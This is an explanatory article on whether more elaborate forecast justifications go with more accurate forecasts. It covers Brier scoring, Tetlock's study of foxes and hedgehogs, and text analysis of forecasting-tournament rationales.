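# Does a more sophisticated justification mean a more accurate forecast?

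## What counts as a sophisticated justification, and how forecasts are scored

A forecast is a statement about the future that events can later prove right or wrong. The easiest kind to check is a probability attached to a question with a set date. Forecasters rarely give only a number. An intelligence analyst adds a memo, a fund manager adds an investment thesis, and a team projecting energy costs may publish a model that runs to a hundred pages. Researchers call the written justification a rationale. They can compare rationales with outcomes in forecasting tournaments, where hundreds or thousands of people put probabilities on the same questions and explain their answers.

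*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) prints a sample answer from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, to the question of whether Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, would visit Seoul before 1 October 2019. The user put the chance at 5% because no North Korean leader had set foot in the city since the partition of Korea. Kim did not visit. If another user had also said 5%, but in six pages, with a history of summits between the two Koreas, thirty links to news reports, and a tree of scenarios with a probability on every branch, the two forecasts would have earned the same score because they are the same number. Most people would probably still trust the longer answer more. It deserves more trust only if at least one of two testable claims is true: that people who work this way give better numbers over many questions, or that the extra work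 improves the number in cases where a one-line answer would have gone wrong.

### Four meanings of "sophisticated"

Length is the easiest thing to measure. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed one of the largest sets of tournament rationales, in which the average text had about 60 words and half had 35 or fewer. A "long" rationale in this research is a solid paragraph or two.

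A rationale can also look sophisticated because it cites sources. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues counted the web links in each rationale (*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, 2022), and Zong and colleagues counted how often forecasters quoted outside material. A carelessly chosen source adds as much to either count as a carefully chosen one.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of complexity in reasoning, and software can score a text for each on a scale from 1 to 7. Elaborative complexity means giving several points for the same side. For example, a forecaster might argue that Kim won't visit Seoul because no North Korean leader ever has, the security risks would be enormous, and the nuclear talks have stalled. Dialectical complexity means weighing points that conflict, such as that no North Korean leader has ever come but Kim has agreed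 in principle to a visit. In earlier work that Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues cite, elaborative complexity went with more confident and extreme views, and dialectical complexity with less confident and extreme ones. Forecasters of world politics err more often by being too sure than by being too cautious, so dialectical complexity ought to improve their accuracy, while elaborative complexity ought to help less or even hurt.

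A justification can also be sophisticated because it uses quantitative models, simulations, scenario trees, or estimates built up from many smaller ones. People often have these methods in mind when they call a forecast rigorous, but tournament rationales contain almost none of them. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues looked for sixty patterns of reasoning in some 55,000 rationales. Fewer than 1% split a question into smaller quantities and estimated each one, and fewer than 1% tested how far an answer moves when an assumption changes. Part of the reason is time. *The Rationale Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes spending half a day on one question that had looked easy. It points out that nearly every tournament sets thirty or more, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. The best data for judging accuracy therefore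 cover short texts, and the evidence on hundred-page models has to come from individual cases.

Two rationales can be equally simple by all four measures and still use quite different reasoning. When a 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile that summer, one forecaster wrote a sentence about how Kim behaves when he feels ignored. Another wrote a sentence noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The first took what psychologists call the inside view, judging the case by its own particulars. The second took the outside view, starting from a comparison class, or set of similar past cases. Forecasters can use such a class to work out a base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. Both sentences are short, and neither cites a source, weighs opposing points or draws on a model, but only the second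 gives a reader a basis for estimating a probability.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to an event that happens scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
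|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Moving from 60% to 90% improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so the higher forecast scores better on average only if such events happen more than three times in four.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for rain forecasts. He wanted a measure that gave forecasters no motive to write down anything except what they believed, and the algebra bears him out. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets it out for an event whose true chance is p and a forecaster who states q. With probability p the score is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q², which gives an expected score of

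p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, and it vanishes when q equals p. Someone who puts down nothing but zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, put it. (His original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2. Some of the tournament literature keeps that scale, on which every score for a yes-or-no question is twice the one given here.)

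Calibration is a narrower idea, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier checked it by tabulating 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, and 40% of the time when the forecaster had put it at 60% to 79%. This is overconfidence, which means being more confident than one's accuracy justifies. Good calibration alone has limited value. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored about 0.10.

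### Why researchers compare forecasters on the same question

A raw Brier score depends heavily on the question. One tournament in 2019 asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or stronger would occur anywhere in the world within about five months. Such earthquakes are very rare, so anyone who said 2% was nearly certain to get a very good score. A close election can give excellent forecasters poor scores. In most tournaments, people also choose which questions to answer. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants in a tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. They attempted 121 of the 199 questions on average, so a person could have improved a raw score simply by picking the easy ones.

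The remedy is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues do this at two levels. To measure how good a single forecast was (forecast-level accuracy), they take the median of the eleven forecasts that other people made just before it, calculate that median's Brier score, and subtract the forecaster's own. Suppose the median was 30% and the forecaster said 10%. If the event does not happen, the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.08 (0.01 against 0.09). If it does happen, the forecaster loses by 0.32 (0.81 against 0.49). To measure how good a person was on average (forecaster-level accuracy), they take the difference between the person's score and the other participants' average on each question, divide it by the spread of scores on that question, and average the results over a season.

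### Why one outcome is weak evidence

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, a forecaster who correctly said 10% scores 0.81, while one who said 30% scores 0.49 and looks more accurate. But by the formula above, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.09 and the second's is 0.13, so the first does better in the long run. That difference of 0.04 is small compared with how much a single outcome changes either score. The p(1 − p) part of the score, which Aldous calls irreducible randomness, is the same for every forecaster.

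It takes many questions for forecasting skill to show. In Aldous's simulations of a hundred-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. With a ten-point advantage, the better forecaster won about nine times in ten. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research team behind much of the tournament literature, estimates from experience that it takes on the order of a hundred questions to separate consistent accuracy from a few lucky guesses. Real tournaments do find consistent skill once they have that many. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) apart over the rest of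 the two years.

When Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had a language model score rationales for quality of reasoning, the scores correlated at r = .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at r = .51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The second correlation is larger because averaging over many questions cancels much of the luck in the outcomes and smooths out the occasional hurried or unusually good rationale. The first therefore understates how closely good reasoning goes with a well-judged forecast. The second rests on at least ten rationales from each person, so a reader can learn less from a single memo than a correlation of .51 suggests.

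### Reading a correlation

A correlation of .19 means little to most people until they turn it into odds. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, explains a conversion that Dunlap published in 1994. Pick two cases at random. The chance that the one higher on the first measure is also higher on the second is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For the heights of fathers and sons, r is .40, which means that if Joe is taller than Sam, Joe's son is taller than Sam's son about 63% of the time. For rationales, an r of .19 means that the better-justified of two forecasts is also the more accurate about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a comparison of two forecasters, an r of .51 gives about 67%.

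The formula assumes that both measures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but forecast scores do not. Most forecasts score a little better or worse than the crowd, a few score very badly, and 9% tied exactly with the crowd in Karvetski, Huang and colleagues' data. The percentages are therefore a rough guide. They are also averages over all pairs, so a reader has better odds when comparing an excellent rationale with a very bad one than when comparing two middling ones.

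### Association, cause and readers' judgment

Even a solid correlation would show only that people who write elaborate justifications also tend to forecast well. Establishing whether elaborating a justification makes the forecast more accurate takes an experiment, or something close to one. A rationale may also be a poor record of the thinking that produced the forecast, because people can settle on 5% first and find their reasons afterwards. Even if good reasoning and accuracy do go together, readers may misjudge which forecasts are accurate, because they fail to recognise good reasoning or respond to something else, such as the length of the justification.

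Skill is the most obvious confound. The Good Judgment Project selected roughly the top 2% of its forecasters for their accuracy, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams whose members explained their forecasts to one another. In the tournament's fourth year, their rationales averaged 83 words, while those of untrained people working alone averaged 28. Accurate forecasters in such teams would probably write more whether or not the writing improved their forecasts.

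Differences in question difficulty can instead make long rationales seem to worsen forecasts in comparisons of raw scores across questions. The earthquake question needs only a line or two about how rare such earthquakes are, while a question about a contested succession or a trade negotiation invites several paragraphs and is harder to get right. Scoring each forecast against others on the same question removes most of this problem, which is another reason to distrust comparisons that skip this step.

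Selective memory is another confound, because people go back and read the justification behind a forecast that came spectacularly true. Aldous simulated a tournament in which 300 imaginary contestants each answered a hundred questions, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The near-perfect forecasters all gave almost the same numbers and so got almost the same score, while a few of the many who were somewhat off happened to err in the direction that events took. Aldous notes that the model treats everyone's errors as independent, which real forecasters' errors are not, and that the better contestants won more often when he made the whole field less accurate. Still, the larger the crowd of forecasters, the more likely it is that the most impressive hit came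 from someone with ordinary judgment and good luck, whose written reasoning will look better in hindsight than it was. Tournaments guard against this by scoring every entry. Nobody kept a similar record of past decades' technology forecasts, and the ones people still quote are often those that turned out strikingly right or strikingly wrong.

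## Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock watched political advisers misjudge the Soviet Union. Liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet system was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power, both camps explained away their wrong predictions, as Tetlock recalled in a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*. People who can fit any event into their theory don't learn that the theory is wrong. Tetlock wanted numerical forecasts, recorded before the event, from enough people on enough questions for luck to average out. He spent about twenty years collecting and scoring them, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

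### The questions and the benchmarks

Tetlock's 284 participants all commented or advised on politics or the economy for a living, and included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Typically they had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock promised them anonymity because wary professionals would not otherwise have taken part. According to The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise*, the questions included whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would oust Gorbachev, whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf, and whether Canada would fall apart. Experts answered questions about regions both inside and outside their specialty.

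Most questions had three possible answers. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10, so a 7 meant a 70% chance. Most questions were about outcomes one to five years ahead.

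Accounts of the book disagree about how many forecasts the study produced. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, give 82,361. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, give about 29,000, and Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give some 28,000 in *About this Issue* (2011), which opened a Cato Unbound online debate about expert prediction. The larger figure most likely counts every probability separately. If each question had three possible answers, 82,361 probabilities would represent about 27,450 forecasts, or slightly more if some questions had only two answers. Tetlock's own figure of 28,000 to 29,000 is therefore the better count of predictions.

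Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical forecasting methods. The crudest, which he calls the chimp, gives each answer a one-third chance. A base-rate rule gives each answer its base rate as a probability. An extrapolation rule predicts that whatever a country has been doing lately will continue. The most elaborate methods were autoregressive distributed lag models, statistical equations that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

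The average expert barely beat chance and did worse than extrapolating from past data. Experts forecasting in their own fields did no better than "dilettantes", Tetlock's name for professionals forecasting outside their fields. They clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which Collins says commentators on the book rarely mention.

Overconfidence accounts for much of this. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that when his experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. That is well above chance on a question with three answers. But the Brier score for such forecasts averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. Had the experts said 70%, the average would have been 0.21. Experts also gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did so more than dilettantes,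 according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock looked for what set the more accurate experts apart. Education, years of experience, access to classified information, and position on the left or right made no significant difference. The strongest predictor was style of thinking, which he measured by asking experts about their mental habits, including their need for closure (how much they wanted definite answers and disliked leaving a matter open). He called the two ends of the scale foxes and hedgehogs, after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing."

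In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, Tetlock concludes that how experts think matters far more than what they think. A hedgehog is an expert who works within one tradition and applies its central idea to everything, whether that idea is free markets, socialism or coming environmental collapse. A fox borrows from several traditions and accepts that they will sometimes contradict each other.

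The scores below come from the book, as reported in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Each score combines several aspects of accuracy into one number. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Extrapolation of the case's recent trend, cautious version | 0.035 |
| Extrapolation of the case's recent trend, aggressive version | 0.025 |
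| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Base rates from the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| Random guessing (the chimp) | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow comparison class | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, broad comparison class | −0.045 |

Foxes did better than random guessing by 0.025, and hedgehogs did worse by 0.015. The best foxes' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%, while the autoregressive models averaged 47%. The two groups overlap, so knowing only that an expert is a fox does not guarantee a better forecast than a hedgehog's. Even the foxes, on average, did worse than a rule of predicting "more of the same".

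The base-rate rows show that a simple method is not necessarily accurate. Frequencies from the recent past did worse than guessing. Base rates matched the experts only when Tetlock calculated them from the years being forecast, which nobody could have done in advance.

Foxes forecast better inside their specialty than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse. LeCompte notes that hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own fields were especially weak. He argues that a rigid view of the world leads to larger errors the further ahead someone projects it, and that hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more. A person with one big theory can treat each new fact as support for it, and so grow more confident without becoming more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues add that experts with a high need for closure were especially likely to exaggerate how well they did on longer-range questions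 in their specialty.

### "Moreover" and "however"

Tetlock also studied how the experts explained their forecasts. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs kept adding arguments for a conclusion they already favoured, and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". They were also far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes kept qualifying their arguments with "but", "although" and "however", and often settled for "maybe". The hedgehog's style is an example of elaborative complexity and the fox's of dialectical complexity, which later researchers used software to score in tournament rationales.

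A hedgehog's justification can therefore be both simple and elaborate. It rests on one idea, and hedgehogs prefer an elegant analysis with few distractions, but the arguments for that idea can run for pages. These arguments all support the same forecast, so each one makes the forecaster more confident. A fox who writes "however" has given a reason against the forecast, and so has some cause to choose a less extreme probability.

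Tetlock could not tell from this whether writing "however" makes anyone more accurate, because a cautious temperament may lead people both to use the word and to give moderate probabilities.

The two groups also differed in how much they changed their minds after a forecast failed. Tetlock had asked some experts in advance how sure they were of their own view of a situation, and how likely various events were if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief on new evidence, uses those answers to calculate how far the expert's confidence should move once the outcome is known. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory and thinks a coup is 90% likely if the theory is true and 30% likely if it is false. If no coup happens, confidence in the theory should fall from 80% to about 36%. Foxes moved 59% of the required distance on average, which would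 leave them at about 54% in this example. Hedgehogs moved 19% of it, and would still be at about 72%. When a forecast came true, though, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%. An expert who updates as the hedgehogs did tends to grow more certain over a career, even if many forecasts fail.

Experts whose forecasts had failed also defended them afterwards, saying that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, that an outside shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake by erring on the safe side. Hedgehogs used these defences more. Collins notes that experts who wanted credit for a near miss almost never gave the same credit to rivals who had predicted something that did not occur.

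### Fame

Well-known experts were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters than obscure ones, but the correlation was mild, and Overcoming Bias lists fame among the background factors that did not reach statistical significance. The link between fame and overconfidence is better supported. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book for *The New Yorker*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked out of the public eye.

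Tetlock's explanation is that the media select for hedgehogs. In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he imagines a television producer choosing between two guests. The first confidently tells a story about a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The second describes sources of instability, then the powerful forces that hold the country together, and says that the status quo will probably continue. The producer books the first guest. Viewers then take an appearance on television as a sign of expertise, when it mostly reflects skill at telling a strong story.

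Readers who have no record of an expert's past accuracy must judge by something else. LeCompte lists institutional affiliation, fame and the amount of detail in the scenario among the usual substitutes, and warns that all of them may be associated with lower accuracy. He adds that experts who construct intricate scenarios are likely to be the most convincing, whether or not they are right. He infers this from Tetlock's book. Tetlock tested how intricate scenarios affect the experts themselves, but did not test what readers believe.

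### Spelling out the possible futures

Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The client imagines a wide range of futures and writes a full story for each, including the forces that would bring it about. Tetlock tried the method on his experts with two topics: the possible breakup of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, and the future of the Japanese economy.

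For Canada, the experts first put probabilities on the plain question, and these added up to about 100%. Then they gave a probability to every branch of a tree of detailed possibilities, which combined separatist election results, the referendum, the state of the economy and the bitterness of the dispute. The branches covered all possible outcomes, so their probabilities should also have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and 209% for foxes.

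Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People give an event a lower probability as a whole than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts when they consider them one at a time. Suppose an expert puts Canada's breakup at 20% and its survival at 80%. Asked about four routes to a breakup, the same expert gives each one 15%, because each makes a believable story and 15% seems modest. The four routes now total 60%, three times the original estimate, and the whole set of futures totals 140%, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Tetlock describes people moving from the abstract possibility to vivid sequences, in which Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta flirts with the United States, until they can hardly keep the remaining possibilities in mind. A related error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as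 more likely than an event the story includes.

Scenario exercises usually end by having people adjust their numbers until they total 100%, but this doesn't remove the distortion. In the example, dividing everything by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% but leaves the probability of the breakup at 43%, more than double the starting figure. Much the same happened to the foxes. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to go back to their first estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had arrived at during the exercise. The foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

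Hedgehogs avoided the inflation because they dismissed most of the scenarios as far-fetched. Foxes who specialised in the subject showed the most inflation, according to Econlib (2006). They probably knew enough to see how each scenario could happen and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. LeCompte reports that the inflation was larger for more detailed scenarios, and larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

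The same people forecast before and after the exercise, so differences in ability cannot explain the result, and this is closer to an experiment than anything else in the book. But it is small, covering only two topics, and the events whose probabilities went up did not happen. If Canada had broken up, the foxes' inflated numbers would have looked far-sighted. Still, probabilities that total 209% are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. And since experts already overpredicted change, an exercise that makes change easier to imagine will usually push them the wrong way. Many readers would call a scenario tree with a probability on every branch a rigorous forecast, but here it made careful thinkers' forecasts worse.

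### Were the questions fair?

The economist Bryan Caplan calls the book awe-inspiring but thinks it underrates experts. Under a rule in Tetlock's appendix, every question had to pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. On Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that this excluded questions whose answers everyone in the field knows, so Tetlock measured experts only where they disagree. In his view, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversies but showed nothing about the settled core of their subjects. On Econlib (2007), he wrote that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. The answer format also helped random guessers. In Collins's example, the options for economic growth did not include a million per cent, so a random guesser could not give an absurd answer.

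Tetlock has accepted part of this criticism. He and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that what researchers find often depends on how hard they look, and that the study had not given experts a reason to do their best. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues wrote that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the book had never shown that experts were no better than chimps. They also reported on forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock and his colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the forecasters had to hurry.

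Caplan's objection applies to the comparison between experts and the chimp. It applies much less to the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, who faced the same kinds of questions, or to the fact that extrapolation rules were more accurate than both. However, it restricts the study's findings to open questions. Where a field has a tested theory, a hedgehog who holds that theory may do as well as anyone.

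Another defence of hedgehogs is that they make the predictions that matter. Gardner and Tetlock grant this in their reply to critics, *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). When something surprising happens, such as a sudden boom or a sharp rise in tension between states, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also predict many surprises that never happen. Whether the correct predictions justify the false alarms is a value judgment that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

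Tetlock rescored the data to see whether any reasonable set of values would put hedgehogs ahead. He gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true, allowed for the difficulty of the questions, and gave partial credit for near misses. Hedgehogs gained from some of these changes, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Some hedgehogs protested that the forecasts covered too short a period for the deep trends to show. Tetlock answered that hedgehogs disagreed about what the deep trends were, so at most a few could turn out right.

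In the same debate, the economist John Cochrane offered a different defence of hedgehogs. He argued that they understand causes, so they should do best at conditional forecasts, such as "if the government adopts this policy, expect that result". Gardner and Tetlock doubted this but agreed that it needed testing. They explained that the test is hard to run because governments seldom adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster meant it, so the forecaster can say that the condition was never met.

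The best case for consulting hedgehogs comes from averaging their forecasts. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the errors of extreme optimists and extreme pessimists cancel out. Tschoegl, a former economic forecaster in Tokyo, saw fund managers use this effect without describing it that way. He and Armstrong summarize the managers' habits as a rule of thumb: talk to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, and average the six forecasts. A hedgehog's memo can thus be useful as one of several, even if a reader would do badly by relying on it alone.

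### What the study says about elaborate reasoning

Tetlock's study is evidence about experts' habits of mind, and it did not compare long justifications with short ones. The experts were filling in a survey, with no public reward for accuracy, and Collins suspects that many answers came off the top of the head. The study therefore provides little evidence about what an expert gains by spending a month on one question. Experts who relied on a single theory, however well they could defend it, forecast worse than those who combined several partial ones. The scenario exercises are better evidence on the effect of adding more reasoning, and in them the extra detail made forecasts worse even for experts who reasoned from many sides.

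The autoregressive models were the most elaborate forecasters in the study and also the most accurate, which complicates any simple preference for plain methods. Such a model bases its confidence on how well its equations fit past data, so an appealing story cannot raise its estimate. But it needs a measured quantity to work on. The blogger at Bayesian Investor, who reviewed the book, could see how Tetlock would build a data series for inflation but not for the end of apartheid. Gardner and Tetlock also caution that sophisticated algorithms tend to work well until they fail, citing Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose models broke down in 1998.

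## What accurate forecasters write: text analysis of tournament rationales

Participants in Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts had little reason to try hard, whereas tournaments gave forecasters scores and a public ranking. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran one such tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five research teams competed on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to forecast alone or in online teams, with or without training in probability. Everyone could explain each forecast in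 a comment box, so the project collected tens of thousands of rationales and a record of how accurate their writers were.

### Length, hedging and quotation

Zong and colleagues took 441 yes-or-no questions from the public website Good Judgment Open and kept the 2,284 users who had written at least five forecast explanations of more than ten tokens (words and punctuation marks) each. They ranked these users by their average Brier score relative to other people's on the same questions and compared the writing of the top 500 with that of the bottom 500.

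The better forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 tokens per rationale against the bottom group's 47. Of the top group's rationales, 18.5% reached 100 tokens, compared with 8.3% of the bottom group's. The top group's prose was also harder to read according to two standard formulas, which rate text as harder when it has long sentences and long or unfamiliar words. Its members quoted outside material in a larger share of their forecasts, used more numbers and less emotional language, and wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. They also hedged more, with software classifying more of their sentences as uncertain.

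These are differences between the two ends of a ranking, with the middle 1,284 people left out, so they overstate how strong the signal would be for a reader in practice. Zong and colleagues also trained programs to identify good forecasters from the text of their rationales alone. The programs distinguished top-500 from bottom-500 users about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used only features of the prose, such as readability, emotional tone and parts of speech, was right 59% of the time, and one that used hedging, quotation and attention to the past was right 66% of the time. Phrases such as "however", "based on the" and "it seems unlikely" predicted the top group, and "will continue to" and "it will be" predicted the bottom group.

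In a harder test, the programs ranked forecasters using only the first rationale each person had ever written. Of the 100 people ranked highest, between 64 and 67 were in the more accurate half. When people were ranked by the Brier score of that same first forecast, the figure was 62. One short rationale therefore gave about as much information about a forecaster as the score of one forecast. That is not much, but the rationale was available before the outcome was known.

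### Why hedging can point both ways

Zong and colleagues then looked at professional stock analysts, who predict companies' profit per share. They collected 16,044 notes on 1,135 companies by 19 analysts at one research firm, each of whom had made at least 100 forecasts. Here they compared each forecast's error with that analyst's own average error, to find which of the analyst's notes were more accurate.

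Accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements than inaccurate ones, the reverse of the result from Good Judgment Open. The two findings are compatible because the Good Judgment Open result compares different people, while this one compares forecasts by the same person. Suppose Ann hedges more than Bob and is the better forecaster. She may still hedge more about an airline with unpredictable fuel costs than about a water company, because the airline is harder to forecast, and her airline forecast will probably be further off.

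Zong and colleagues found that the more accurate of the 19 analysts tended to hedge more, with a correlation of −.24 between hedging and average error. With so few people, a correlation that size could easily be chance, and some analysts covered companies that were harder to forecast. The explanation is plausible but not well tested. If it is right, a reader with only one memo from a stranger cannot tell whether its "may" and "could" come from a careful writer or a hard question.

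### Which kinds of complexity go with accuracy

Comparing top and bottom forecasters doesn't separate the length of their rationales from the content. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) tried to do that in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, using two sets of tournament data. The first came from a 2019 IARPA tournament, in which 485 people hired through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote 27,507 usable rationales. The second covered four years of the Good Judgment Project and included 69,263 rationales. The researchers averaged the properties of each person's rationales and correlated those averages with the person's accuracy. The figures here come from a working paper circulated under another title before publication.

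Software scored the texts for dialectical complexity (weighing opposing points) and elaborative complexity (adding points on the same side). Karvetski and colleagues quote two answers to the 2019 question about a North Korean missile launch. One writer noted the launches in May, saw no sign of a slowdown, and added that the regime would want to show its independence. The other described a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, and thought a distracted American president might tempt North Korea into another launch. But this writer also pointed out that too much attention could cause trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely. The software gave the first answer 1.5 out of 7 for overall complexity and the second 4.

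No existing software could detect whether a rationale used a comparison class, so the researchers labelled 200 rationales by hand and trained a program to recognise the vocabulary of those that did, such as "last", "average" and "highest". The program's scores correlated at .52 with one researcher's blind ratings of new rationales.

| Property of a person's rationales | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
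|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Use of comparison classes | .18 | .32 |
| Number of words | .12 | below .28 |
| Elaborative complexity | .11 | below .28 |
| Number of web links | not significant | positive, below .28 |

Forecasters who write longer rationales tend to be more accurate, but only weakly. By the conversion described earlier, a correlation of .12 means that the wordier of two forecasters is the more accurate about 54% of the time. The figure is 56% for dialectical complexity, which has a correlation of .20, and 60% for comparison classes, at .32. Longer texts have more room for all of these features, and in the 2019 data the number of words correlated above .70 with both kinds of complexity and with comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues therefore tested which properties predicted accuracy better than length did. Dialectical complexity, comparison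 classes and the overall complexity score did so in both studies. Elaborative complexity, which involves adding points on one side, did no visible harm but was not a better predictor than length in either study.

The higher correlations in the second study should be interpreted with some caution because it pooled untrained people working alone, trained teams, and superforecasters. Those conditions changed both how people wrote and how accurate they were, so part of the .32 reflects differences between the groups. However, the program that detects comparison classes is noisy, which tends to lower correlations.

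Forecasters' own descriptions of their reasoning predicted accuracy less well than text analysis of their rationales did. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Ticking it correlated at .15 with accuracy, while the program's scores for the same people's rationales correlated at .33.

Hedging words were not a reliable sign of accuracy either. They correlated with accuracy at .17 in the 2019 tournament but at only .03 in the Good Judgment Project, where training in probability made people more accurate and less tentative. A trained forecaster can express uncertainty by writing "20%" instead of "perhaps".

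### Do citations help?

The number of web links is the closest measure of how well cited a rationale is, and its relationship with accuracy is mixed. In the Good Judgment Project, more accurate forecasters posted more links. This correlation was statistically significant, but not reliably stronger than the one between accuracy and length. In the 2019 tournament, neither links nor quotation correlated significantly with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because all participants in 2019 could read one another's rationales, so a useful article soon helped everyone and gave its finder no advantage.

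Working conditions also affected the number of links. Among rationales of equal length, those written in teams had about 0.16 more links than those written alone, and those written by superforecasters had another 0.16. People in teams post links partly to help their teammates, so a lone forecaster may have read the same article and seen no reason to post it.

### Rewarding good reasoning instead of accuracy

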